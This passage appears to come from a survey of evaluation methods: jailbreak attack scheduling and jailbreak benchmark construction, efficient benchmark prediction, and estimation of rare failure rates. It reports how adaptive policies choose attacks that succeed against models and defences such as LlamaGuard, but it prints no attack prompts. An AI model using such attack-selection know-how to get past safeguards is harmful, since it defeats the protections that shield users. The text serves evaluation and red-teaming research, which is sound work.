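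A ranking of attacks may change with the number of attempts allowed, as well as with a new model or defence. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that success within K attempts is a share of requests, not of responses, so it rises with K even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 90 attempts succeed on about 60 per cent of requests. In one of the paper's tests, an attack that could collect up to 25 responses led an attack with a single response by 32 points. When both could collect at most five, the first attack trailed by 50 points, although the researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches it ran.

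The choice of judge matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models, and one of them came first or last depending on how they judged success. Its success rate was 96.0 per cent when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted, but 2.7 per cent when a language model scored how specific and convincing the responses were. A scheduler that learned from the refusal-phrase judge would spend its budget on an attack that rarely produces a harmful answer.

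Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, 2026) also treat the choice among known attacks as a bandit problem. They suggest continuing to learn throughout a test because earlier rankings may be out of date.

Sometimes there is no history to start from. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, a random order of the 30 attacks succeeded on 5 per cent of requests at the first attempt and 19 per cent within five. Thompson sampling that began with no information reached 40 and 64 per cent, and its first attempts succeeded slightly more often than those of the historical ranking (36 per cent). The ranking with feedback did less well without history, at 32 and 61 per cent, probably because a failed attack drops only a few places, so the attacks that GPT-4o ranks low are seldom tried. The figures for tests without history are all whole percentages, which averages over five orders would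 rarely produce, so each may come from a single order.

The order of the requests matters because early results affect which attacks the policy tries later. Across the six settings in the table, success within five attempts varied between orders by 2 to 8 points for Thompson sampling and by at most 2 points for the ranking with feedback. Some of Thompson sampling's variation may come from its random draws. Under LlamaGuard, its success varied by 7 points and the average gain over the historical ranking was 6.4 points, so one run would be weak evidence of how much feedback helps.

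The policies also differ in cost. GPT-4o processes about 12,000 tokens per request to produce a ranking, although about 90 per cent of its input is cached and therefore cheaper. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, the ranking with feedback reduced the tokens spent on attacks from 3,535 to 2,446 per request. Thompson sampling reduced them to 2,426 without using any tokens for ranking. GPT-4o's ranking added only about two points to success within five attempts in this setting, so Thompson sampling seems the better choice. Under LlamaGuard, the ranking added nine points, which makes its extra tokens easier to justify.

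### Which prompts make a fixed benchmark

Adaptive scheduling makes models hard to compare because each one faces different attacks. A fixed benchmark avoids this by using the same prompts for every model. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) builds one by running published attacks against four small, openly available development models (two Llama, one Gemma and one OLMo) and selecting prompts from the results.

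The researchers used four attack methods to turn each of 200 harmful goals into many prompts, then selected 500 prompts from this pool. They tested these 500 on ten models that had not been used in the selection, so the success rates are not inflated by selecting and measuring on the same models.

They compared four selection rules:

- Random selection ignores the development models' results.
- RankBySuccess takes the prompts that succeed against the most development models.
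- BestPerGoal goes through the goals in turn. For each goal, it takes the prompt that succeeds against the most development models not already covered by a chosen prompt for that goal.
- CombinedSelection takes the most successful prompt for each goal, then fills the remaining places by success alone.

All figures in the table are percentages. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95 per cent confidence intervals for the attack success rate do not overlap. Coverage is the share of the 200 goals with at least one prompt in the benchmark. The last column is the share of goals on which the average model failed at least once. Zhang and colleagues built a second pool from four multi-turn attacks.

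| Pool and rule | Mean attack success rate | Separability | Coverage | Goals with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn, random | 53.1 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 66.7 |
| Single turn, RankBySuccess | 81.8 | 71.1 | 77.5 | 66.9 |
| Single turn, BestPerGoal | 73.3 | 84.4 | 100 | 85.4 |
| Single turn, CombinedSelection | 80.3 | 75.6 | 100 | 81.0 |
| Several turns, random | 46.0 | 68.9 | 90.5 | 59.5 |
| Several turns, RankBySuccess | 77.5 | 71.1 | 89.5 | 76.1 |
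| Several turns, BestPerGoal | 64.0 | 62.2 | 100 | 85.5 |
| Several turns, CombinedSelection | 78.1 | 80.0 | 100 | 83.0 |

In the single-turn pool, choosing prompts by attack success raised the mean attack success rate by almost 29 percentage points but removed 45 of the 200 goals from the benchmark. The share of goals on which the average model failed hardly changed. The extra successes came mostly from more working prompts for the same goals, much as a red team can collect many versions of one failure.

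Choosing by success also made the models harder to tell apart. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the number of pairs with separate intervals fell from 39 to 32. A prompt that succeeds against every model, or that every model refuses, adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot affect the ranking. HarmBench, the existing benchmark that supplied the goals, had a mean success rate of only 18.4 per cent with its plain requests, and its separability was 75.6 per cent.

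Confidence intervals narrow as success rates approach 100 per cent, but the gaps between models shrink faster. For example, suppose two models differ by half a unit on the Rasch scale. On 500 prompts of medium difficulty, attacks might succeed 56 per cent of the time against one and 44 per cent against the other. The intervals extend about 4.3 points either way, so they do not overlap. On prompts that are three units more effective, the rates become 96.3 and 94.0 per cent, with intervals of about 1.7 and 2.1 points either way. These intervals overlap, although the models still differ by half a unit.

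At least six of the ten models tested were near this ceiling on the benchmark built with RankBySuccess. Gemma 2 27B, the fifth safest, failed on 90.2 per cent of the prompts. The safest model, a version of Llama 3 8B with a built-in defence, failed on only 7.0 per cent. Prompts that worked on ordinary models had little effect on it, but the test cannot show whether other prompts in the pool would have worked better.

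BestPerGoal restores the balance because it gives a prompt no credit for succeeding against models that the selected prompts already succeed against. Suppose prompts X and Y both succeed against development models 1, 2 and 3, while prompt Z succeeds only against model 4. RankBySuccess takes X and Y before Z. BestPerGoal takes X and then Z, because Y would only repeat X's effect on the four models, while Z reveals a weakness that only model 4 has.

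The rule may also work partly because some of its choices are arbitrary. With 500 places and 200 goals, each goal gets two or three prompts. If the first prompt for a goal succeeds against all four development models, every other prompt for that goal scores zero, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Some of the benchmark may therefore resemble a random sample, which had the highest separability in the single-turn pool. This would also help explain why BestPerGoal has a lower success rate than RankBySuccess.

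The trade-off did not appear in the multi-turn pool, where RankBySuccess separated slightly more pairs than random selection and BestPerGoal separated the fewest. CombinedSelection had the highest success rate and separability. Each pair accounts for 2.2 percentage points of separability, so small differences mean little. The fall of nearly 16 points in the single-turn pool is larger, but it may not be typical of other pools. CombinedSelection seems the safer default because it covered every goal and came within two points of the best success rate in both pools.

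### Bias towards the development models

A benchmark built on a few models could be unfair to other models in the same families. For example, prompts that succeed against small Llama models may exploit weaknesses that larger Llama models share. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by removing one family from the development models and rebuilding the benchmark. Without the Llama models, the success rate fell from 93.8 to 93.6 per cent against Llama 3.1 70B and from 7.0 to 5.6 per cent against the specially defended Llama. Without the Gemma model, it fell from 90.2 to 88.6 per cent against Gemma 2 27B and from 97.4 to 96.8 per cent against Gemma 3 12B. Of these four models, only Gemma 2 27B changed rank, moving from fifth to fourth safest.

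The researchers conclude that there is no evidence of significant bias. All four rates fell, as they would with a small bias, but a selection based on fewer development models would probably be less effective against any model. Three of the four rates were also above 90 per cent, so close to the maximum that a bias would be hard to detect. The test suggests that there is no large bias, but it can't rule out a small one.

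The rankings were fairly stable as well. Removing any one family changed the order of two or three of the 45 pairs. Building a new benchmark from the same pool without any of the original prompts changed the order of four pairs. Since 13 pairs already had overlapping intervals, a few reversals are expected.

The prompts may not work as well on current models, since the tested systems include GPT-4o and o1, which are now several generations old. Zhang and colleagues expect benchmark developers to rerun the procedure as new models and attacks appear. Filtering prompts based on particular models' results can also distort later rankings.

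### Seeds for the MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, looks for almost the opposite kind of prompt. Its jailbreak benchmark, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measures how much attacks weaken a model's safeguards. Each model receives plain harmful requests, called seeds, and then the same seeds transformed by an attack. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses without attacks minus the share with them. If most models already answer a seed unsafely, an attack can do little to make the result worse.

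The selection has four steps.

1. Twelve models respond to about 12,000 practice prompts, and an automated judge labels each response safe or unsafe.
2. Within each type of hazard, the evaluators keep the prompts with at least two unsafe responses.
3. They rank these by the number of safe responses and keep the top 75.
4. Two people choose 24 of the 75, preferring short, clear requests that different attacks can transform consistently.

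With 11 types of hazard, this produces 264 seeds. Requiring two unsafe responses is meant to ensure that the evidence that a request can lead to harm doesn't depend on one unusual model. The ranking then favours requests that most models handle safely, so the ideal candidate has exactly two unsafe responses out of 12.

A request can easily get two flags by mistake. Maple and colleagues measured a false-flag rate of 37.9 per cent on responses to attacks. Even if the judge wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of safe responses to plain requests, a request that all 12 models answered safely would receive two or more flags about 12 per cent of the time. With roughly 1,000 practice prompts per hazard, about 120 such requests would pass the filter, and most would rank at the top because they had exactly two flags. The human reviewers could not easily catch this, because they would expect to see clearly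 harmful requests that every model refuses.

The results fit this concern. The rule kept only seeds with an unsafe rate of at least 16.7 per cent among the 12 screening models. Among the eight models in the benchmark, the rate without attacks was 11.08 per cent overall and only 1.56 per cent for violent crimes. The eight models may be safer than the 12 used for screening, but rates also tend to fall on a second test when evaluators chose items partly because of chance results on the first. Maple and colleagues caution that the seeds are not a random sample of each hazard.

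Maple and colleagues first chose attacks for coverage, with at least one from each of eight categories. For each attack, they then used the settings that succeeded most often on about 15 other prompts and three models. They intended to exclude from the benchmark any model used in creating or tuning the attacks, but its eight models include Qwen2.5-7B, which was used in generating the prompts for one attack and was one of the three models used to choose the settings.

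The evaluators acknowledge that Qwen2.5-7B's Resilience Gap may therefore be too large. The results include 11 attacks, and removing the one the model helped to generate could lower its unsafe rate by at most (1 − R)/10, where R is its unsafe rate under attack. If R were 40 per cent, the limit would be 6 points. The evaluators calculate that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. This limit does not cover the settings of the other attacks, which they also chose partly for their success against Qwen2.5-7B. They could measure that effect by choosing the settings again without the model, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed whole families from their development models.

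## The case for random selection

An evaluator who draws questions at random with equal probability needs no surrogate and no earlier results. The sample's average is an unbiased estimate of the full-pool score for any model, and a textbook formula gives its standard error. For a pass-or-fail score, that error is at most 0.5/√n, or about 7 percentage points with 50 questions. If the evaluator draws the sample after the developer has handed over the model, the developer can't tune the model to those specific questions. The sample also still represents the pool if the evaluator later changes the judge or wants a separate score for one topic, whereas questions chosen to suit one judge may be a poor choice for another.

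The drawback of random selection is imprecision, since reducing the standard error to 2 points can take 625 questions. A random sample also contains few rare failures, so random selection suits scores and rankings better than red teaming. Sceptics of active selection accept that evaluators can improve on a plain average of random questions, but they doubt that the choice of questions accounts for much of the improvement.

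### Three ingredients

Methods that estimate a full-pool score from a few questions differ in which questions they run, how they estimate the results of the others, and what data from reference models they assume is available. If a new method changes all three and beats a simple average over randomly chosen questions, the comparison can't show which change helped. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) separates the first two by treating each question as a feature in a regression, so that choosing questions becomes feature selection and estimating the score becomes ordinary prediction.

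| Method | Questions run | Estimate of the full score | Data from reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | Random | Average | None |
| Random sample with regression | Random | Regression on the sampled results | Answers to the sampled questions, and full scores |
| Anchor points | One from each cluster of questions with similar past results | Average weighted by cluster size | Answers to every question |
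| gp-IRT | One from each cluster of questions with similar fitted parameters | Mix of a weighted average and item response predictions | Answers to every question |
| Adaptive test | The most informative one, given the answers so far | Item response predictions | Enough answers to calibrate every question |

The last column is easy to overlook. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, that a full table of earlier answers takes many complete evaluations to build unless public results exist. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method that can use an incomplete table, even one in which different models answered different questions.

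### Regression on a random sample

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared eleven methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. They used a random three quarters of the models as references and ran each of the others on only 50 questions. Their baseline draws the 50 questions at random and fits

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢyᵢ

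to the reference models, where yᵢ is a model's result on question i. With few reference models, many sets of weights would fit equally well. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty, λΣwᵢ², for large weights.

The plain average of 50 random questions missed the full score by 4.8 points on average. Ridge regression on 50 random questions reduced the error to 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for gp-IRT, which chooses its questions by clustering. When Zhang and colleagues searched 10,000 random subsets for the one with the best cross-validated predictions, the error fell to 2.7 points, so regression on a random sample had produced about 90 per cent of the improvement. The anchor-points method selects questions carefully but uses only a weighted average, and its error was 4.9 points, no better than the plain average of random questions.

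Zhang and colleagues also claim that a plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, but their averaged results do not support this. The plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50. Based on interpolation between their figures, the plain average would need about 120 questions to match regression. That is still a modest number of extra questions for an evaluator who has no reference results.

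Bowyer and colleagues looked for a better way of choosing questions while keeping the predictor the same. Their selection rule, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), starts with the question whose results reveal most about the reference models' full scores. It then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy:

I(question, full score) / average I(question, questions already chosen),

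where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the same reference models passed two questions, the second adds little, so the rule tends to pass it over.

They tried two predictors, ridge regression and kernel ridge regression. The second also uses products of pairs of results, so getting two particular questions right can count for more, or less, than the sum of their separate weights. With 30 reference models and a tenth of the questions on seven benchmarks, a plain random average had an error of 2.80 points. Kernel ridge regression had an error of 1.86 points on the best of 10,000 random subsets and 1.54 on the mRMR questions. With ordinary ridge regression, the errors were 1.93 and 1.79. Compared with the best random subset, the mRMR questions therefore cut the error by 17 per cent with kernel ridge regression and 7 per cent with ordinary ridge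 regression.

Selection mattered more for rankings. A plain average over the mRMR questions put about 9 per cent of model pairs in the wrong order, as did kernel ridge regression on the same questions. A plain average over random questions got about 11.5 per cent of pairs wrong, although Bowyer and colleagues report that figure separately and averaged it slightly differently. The mRMR rule favours questions of medium difficulty, on which models differ most, so even a simple count of correct answers ranks the models well. With only 15 reference models, though, the rule could not reliably identify the informative questions, and gp-IRT had lower errors.

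### Pairing a random sample with a correction

Regression across reference models gives up the main guarantee of random sampling, because the accuracy of its estimate depends on the relationship it found among earlier models. The augmented inverse-propensity estimator, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, keeps that guarantee. It works in four steps.

1. The evaluator runs the new model on n questions drawn at random.
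2. For this model alone, the evaluator fits a regression across those n questions. The inputs for a question are the reference models' results on it, and the output is the new model's result.
3. The regression predicts the new model's result on every question in the pool.
4. The evaluator adjusts the sample average for any difference between the sample and the pool:

estimate = average result on the sample + (average prediction over the pool − average prediction on the sample).

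Suppose the new model answers 80 per cent of the sampled questions correctly, and the predictions average 76 per cent on the sample and 72 per cent over the pool. The sample was probably easier than the pool, so the estimate drops to 80 + 72 − 76, or 76 per cent. If the predictions gave every question the same value, the last two terms would cancel and the estimate would be the sample average, 80 per cent.

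"Inverse propensity" means dividing each result by its chance of selection, as in the weighted draws of active testing, and "augmented" means adding the predictions. In an even sample, the weights are equal and drop out of the formula. Even if the regression is wrong, the estimator is consistent, meaning its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

How much the method helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the predicted and actual results. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can reduce the variance by at most a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N). On models similar to the references, its error with 50 questions was 30 per cent lower than that of the plain average, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7. Ridge regression across models did better there, lowering the error by 37 per cent.

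### Why a stronger model breaks the prediction

The two kinds of regression behave very differently when a new model is better than every reference model. For example, a pool might contain 600 ordinary questions and 400 hard ones. Every reference model has failed all the hard questions and passed between 20 and 90 per cent of the ordinary ones, so their scores on the full pool range from 12 to 54 per cent. A new model passes all the ordinary questions and 300 of the hard ones, so its true score is 90 per cent.

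A random sample of 50 contains about 30 ordinary and 20 hard questions. The new model should pass about 45 of them, so the plain average is about right, with a standard error of 4.1 points. Regression across the reference models gives the hard questions no weight, because the results on them never varied. In effect it multiplies the pass rate on the ordinary questions by 0.6, so it predicts a score of about 60 per cent. Running more questions would not help, because the new model's correct answers to hard questions would still not count.

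The augmented estimator avoids this because it is fitted to the new model's own results. In those results, the model passes nearly all the questions that at least one reference model passed and about three quarters of the others, which gives an estimate of about 90 per cent. But the standard error is 3.8 points, hardly better than that of the plain average, because the reference results are identical on all 400 hard questions and so can't help predict which of those questions the new model will fail.

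Choosing questions by how well they separated the reference models would make matters worse. This method would select no hard questions, so the new model would pass everything it was given, and its results would be consistent with any score from 60 to 100 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real results when they used the weakest half of the models as references and tested the strongest 30 per cent. The table shows the average error in percentage points with 50 and 200 questions.

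| Method | Similar models, 50 | Similar models, 200 | Stronger models, 50 | Stronger models, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, ridge regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, ridge regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample, augmented estimator | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

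Quadrupling the budget more than halved the plain average's error on stronger models but left most of the regression's error, because that error was bias. With 50 questions, the augmented estimator beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, by about 13 per cent on average. With 200 questions, the advantage fell to about 2 per cent. Much of the data behind the sceptics' own baseline is therefore evidence against using it on a new frontier model, for which they would recommend the augmented estimator or a larger random sample.

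Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with their own methods and added a test that left out whole model families. Each figure below is the average error, in points, using 30 reference models and a tenth of the questions. In the last two columns, the models under test are again the strongest 30 per cent, and the references come from the weakest 70 or 50 per cent. The unseen-family test covers six of the seven benchmarks.

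| Questions | Prediction | Similar models | Unseen family | References from weakest 70% | References from weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Random | Augmented estimator | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Clusters | gp-IRT | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Kernel ridge regression | 1.9 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| mRMR | Kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |

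Leaving one family (Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama or 01.AI) out of the references made predictions for that family only slightly worse, though other models of similar strength remained among the references each time. The predictions were much worse when the models under test were stronger than all the references, even if the strongest references came right up to the range of the models under test. The two kernel methods then had the same error of 7.6 points, so neither way of choosing questions could make up for the predictor's failure on stronger models. Both methods also ranked the strong models poorly. With references from the weakest half, the mRMR method put 24 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, twice as many as a plain average over random questions.

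gp-IRT held up much better than regression, probably because its fitted ability can rise above the abilities of all the reference models. It was still less accurate than the plain random average on strong models in both studies.

### Adaptive testing on a production agent

A company may test successive versions of one product, each only slightly different from the last. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an analytics agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The study uses 574 runs collected over 52 days, the first 287 to calibrate its methods and the last 287 to test them.

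They tried two adaptive tests. The simpler one uses the Rasch model, which gives each run one ability. The other gives each run several abilities and picks the question that most reduces the joint uncertainty about them. Both fill in the remaining questions with predictions. The main fixed alternative sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into as many groups as the budget allows, and runs the middle question from each. Its score is a weighted average and uses no predictions. The table gives the average error in points.

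| Questions run | Random, plain average | Fixed, spread over difficulty | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.37 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The adaptive test that modeled several abilities was the most accurate at every budget. With 100 questions, it was about as accurate as a test of 180 randomly selected questions would have been. The version that modeled one ability was less accurate than random selection with 50 questions and about equal with 100, so adaptive selection alone did not guarantee an improvement.

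The random baseline here is a plain average, so its gap from the adaptive tests reflects both selection and prediction. On other benchmarks, regression alone made 50 random questions as useful as about 120, a proportionally larger gain than from 100 to 180. The fixed questions give a cleaner comparison because they involve no prediction. With 200 questions, spreading them over the range of difficulty cut the error by 20 per cent.

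More elaborate ways of choosing a fixed set of questions did worse. From 200 questions onwards, two kinds of clustering had higher errors than random sampling. Another method reused old results for questions that had almost always been passed or almost always been failed in the past week. Its error was 1.54 points when it ran 69 per cent of the benchmark, while random sampling had an error of 0.93 points with slightly fewer questions. If an agent improved, its old failures would still count, lowering the estimate each time. This may be why the method ranked the runs well despite its larger errors.

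She and Lin deployed the fixed set of questions spread across difficulty levels, even though the best adaptive test was more accurate. Their system runs questions in parallel, while an adaptive test has to wait for results before choosing the next question. Using the same questions each time also lets developers see which answers changed. A random sample drawn once and reused would have both advantages.

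The fixed set transferred fairly well to 299 runs of five other families of agents. With 200 questions and some help from item response predictions, its error was 1.47 points, against 1.86 for random sampling. But in one family of 51 runs, it had a lower rank correlation with the full benchmark than random questions did (0.51 against 0.62). Calibrating the question difficulties on 14 runs from a single day gave nearly the same error as using all 287. This evidence all comes from one organisation's benchmark, and She and Lin did not measure how often a shortened test would miss a harmful change to the agent.

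### The reply from advocates of active selection

Advocates of active selection can point to gains that remain when the prediction model is much the same. In the production study, the adaptive test and one of the clustering methods used the same kind of several-ability model. With 200 questions, the error was 1.03 points for the adaptive test and 2.12 for the clustering method. The comparison is imperfect because the clustering method mixed the model's predictions with a weighted average, and the clusters themselves did worse than random questions. Still, a difference that large is hard to attribute to prediction alone. The right comparison would have been a random sample scored with the same model.

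They can also object that the weakest half of a leaderboard poorly represents what evaluators know when a new model arrives, because the references usually include the best models of the previous few months. Wu and colleagues used weighted random draws and corrected predictions much as the augmented estimator does, and their method kept its gains on models newer than those in the history. Random draws with unequal probabilities can therefore be combined with a regression correction, so evaluators do not always have to choose between them.

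Some active methods need no reference models, so they don't depend on past results that a jump in ability could make obsolete. Ling and colleagues describe methods that choose questions by their text, by the skills they require, or by an easily obtained signal from the model under test, such as its confidence. They caution that questions with different wording may test the same ability, and that relying on a weak signal can miss important questions. The surrogate methods of Berrada and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues also work without past results, though their gains were modest.

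Those gains require extra computation. On the 198 graduate-level science questions, Liu and colleagues' smaller model had to produce 1,980 answers to reduce the number of labels needed from 30 to 22. This is worthwhile if experts charge a lot for each label, but not if a script can grade the answers. The comparisons for both methods also used a plain average of the random sample, although a surrogate's predictions could have improved that estimate too.

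Ashouritaklimi and colleagues may have made the fairest comparison so far. They found that non-uniform sampling beat uniform sampling when both used the same kind of correction, but their comparison included no language models.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

An evaluator could settle most of this by replaying complete results. They would calibrate every method on models released before a cut-off date and treat all later models as new. The later models' full results would supply the true scores, but each method would be given only the results for the questions it selected.

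The evaluator would then test each selection rule at the same budgets, say 50, 100, 200 and 500 questions. The rules should include a uniform random sample, a random sample stratified by difficulty, weighted random draws, a fixed mRMR set and an adaptive test. Every selection would feed the same three predictors: ridge regression across models, an item response model with several abilities, and a regression fitted to the new model's own answers. That last regression can be corrected for uneven sampling only if each question had a known chance of selection, so the evaluator would have to report it uncorrected for the fixed set and the adaptive test. The evaluator would compare methods that use no reference data separately, giving the random sample the same surrogate as those methods.

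The evaluator should report errors separately for new models within the references' range of scores and for those above it, because an average over all new models could hide a failure on the strongest few. Rankings should also be reported separately, since the choice of questions seems to matter a lot for them. If the selection rules differ little once they share a predictor, the sceptics are right about scores. If weighted or adaptive selection is still clearly better than random selection on models stronger than any reference, the result supports its advocates, but the evaluator must still decide whether the improvement is worth more than the additional random questions that the same money would buy.

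## Whether a targeted search can yield a failure rate

A targeted search finds failures, but the share of its tests that fail mostly reflects how well it searches rather than how common failures are in the pool. On one of the pools used to test Bayesian Red Teaming, that share was about thirteen times the share under random selection. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate, although it may contain no failures.

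Some evaluators search for failures and count what they find, while others want to estimate how often failures would happen. Those who search can argue that one confirmed failure is enough for a developer to start on a fix, and that a small random test with no failures gives false reassurance. Those who estimate can reply that the number of failures found grows with the search budget, so it can't show whether a new version is safer than the last one or whether a failure is rare enough to accept.

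*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) treats finding a failure and estimating the failure rate as separate problems. A search ends at the first failure, while an estimate has to give the probability of failure under the ordinary mix of situations. Importance weights can produce that estimate from uneven samples, but it is less clear how well this works when failures are so rare that the evaluator has few to learn from.

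### Why random testing runs out

If a model fails with probability p, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs enough tests for this chance to fall to 5 per cent at p = 0.0001:

n = log(0.05)/log(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p tests without a failure, or 30,000 tests for a rate of 1 in 10,000. A model that fails once in 20,000 tests is good enough to meet that target, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through all 30,000 without a failure.

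Estimating the failure rate takes even more tests than showing that it is low. As a fraction of the rate, the standard error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A standard error of 10 per cent of the rate therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about a million tests if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to show that the accident rate is below 1 in 100 million miles. At 95 per cent confidence, that takes about 300 million miles without an accident.

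### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues worked with two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a car around a track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent has to keep a humanoid body standing and fails if the body falls. The evaluator can choose the shape of the track or the body's starting pose, but other parts of the run are random, so the same choice may lead to a failure on one run and not on the next.

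The natural surrogate is a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting situation. But after about 300,000 episodes (single runs of the task) of training, a typical humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough failures to train the predictor would have taken longer than training the agent.

The predictor was trained on weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. Earlier stages of the agent's training had already produced this data, some of it with random noise added to the agent's actions. The predictor's inputs were the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of noise. To test the finished agent, the evaluator sets the stage to final and the noise to zero.

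At each step of a search, the evaluator generates random starting situations (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid) and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. This repeats until the agent fails. For the search, the table gives medians over five agents. The last two columns give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95 per cent of attempts.

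| Task | Episodes to first failure, random | Episodes to first failure, search | Episodes to estimate the rate, random | Episodes to estimate the rate, weighted draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. On the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

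The results of these searches can't be reweighted into a useful failure rate. With 1,000 candidates, the agent runs on a situation of median risk only if the other 999 all have lower predictions, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The importance weight for such a run is mathematically defined, but the evaluator would never see one to apply it to.

### From the predictor to a rate

To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor but favored likely failures less strongly. They drew situations in proportion to the square root of the predicted failure probability f(x), as in the √p rule for active testing. The procedure has four steps.

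1. The evaluator draws a situation x from the ordinary mix.
2. The evaluator keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discards it without running the agent.
3. The agent runs on each situation kept, and the evaluator divides the result (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) by √f(x).
4. The evaluator averages these values and multiplies by the average of √f(x) over a large number of random situations. This last average is cheap because it only requires the predictor.

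A situation with a predicted risk of 1 in 100 is therefore ten times as likely to be kept as one with a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000. If every prediction is too high by the same factor, the error cancels between the third and fourth steps. So the predictor can learn from agents that fail far too often, as long as it learns which situations are riskier than others.

Estimating the failure rate with weighted draws took about 15 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. These savings are large, but far smaller than the savings in finding a failure. Finding one humanoid failure took 33 episodes, while estimating the rate took 15,000. Estimation takes more episodes because it has to cover all the situations in which the agent fails, while a search can keep returning to the worst one found so far. The estimate was also rough, since a true rate of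 1 in 110,000 could be estimated as anywhere from 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 37,000.

A rough estimate can still be enough to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, which left no way to choose among them. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was at least three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

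All this assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. One comparison partly supports this. For each humanoid agent, the team replayed the situations that had caused failures during training. This usually found a failure much sooner than random testing, but one agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed elsewhere. The predictor did better than replay because it could generalise from old failures to similar situations. It would not help with an entirely new kind of failure, such as one that only became possible when the agent acquired a new skill.

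### Five nines in language models

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. "Five nines" means 99.999 per cent reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that rate to within 10 per cent would take about ten million random tests.

They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each. Each model answered a version several times and failed it if no more than half of the answers were correct. The failures were very unevenly spread. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7. In a problem about harvesting fruit, 81 per cent of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved a field of 35 units.

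Their method starts by giving every name and number an equal chance. After each of ten rounds of tests, it raises the probability of values that are common among the failures, using importance weights to allow for how often each value came up. Each update moves the probabilities a tenth of the way towards the values' weighted shares of the failures. The juggling problem has 31 fractions, so 2/7 starts with a 3 per cent chance. If each round produced enough failures to measure the share for 2/7 accurately, its chance would end at about 55 per cent.

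The table gives the estimated failure rate and, after the slash, how many times fewer tests the method needed than even sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval.

| Model and problem | Majority of 4 answers | Majority of 8 | Majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 0.87% / 1.1 | 0.13% / 2.8 | 0.10% / 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, length of a fish | 0.15% / 3.7 | 0.09% / 6.5 | 0.06% / 16 |
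| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 5.5% / 1.1 | 3.4% / 1.0 | 2.6% / 1.0 |

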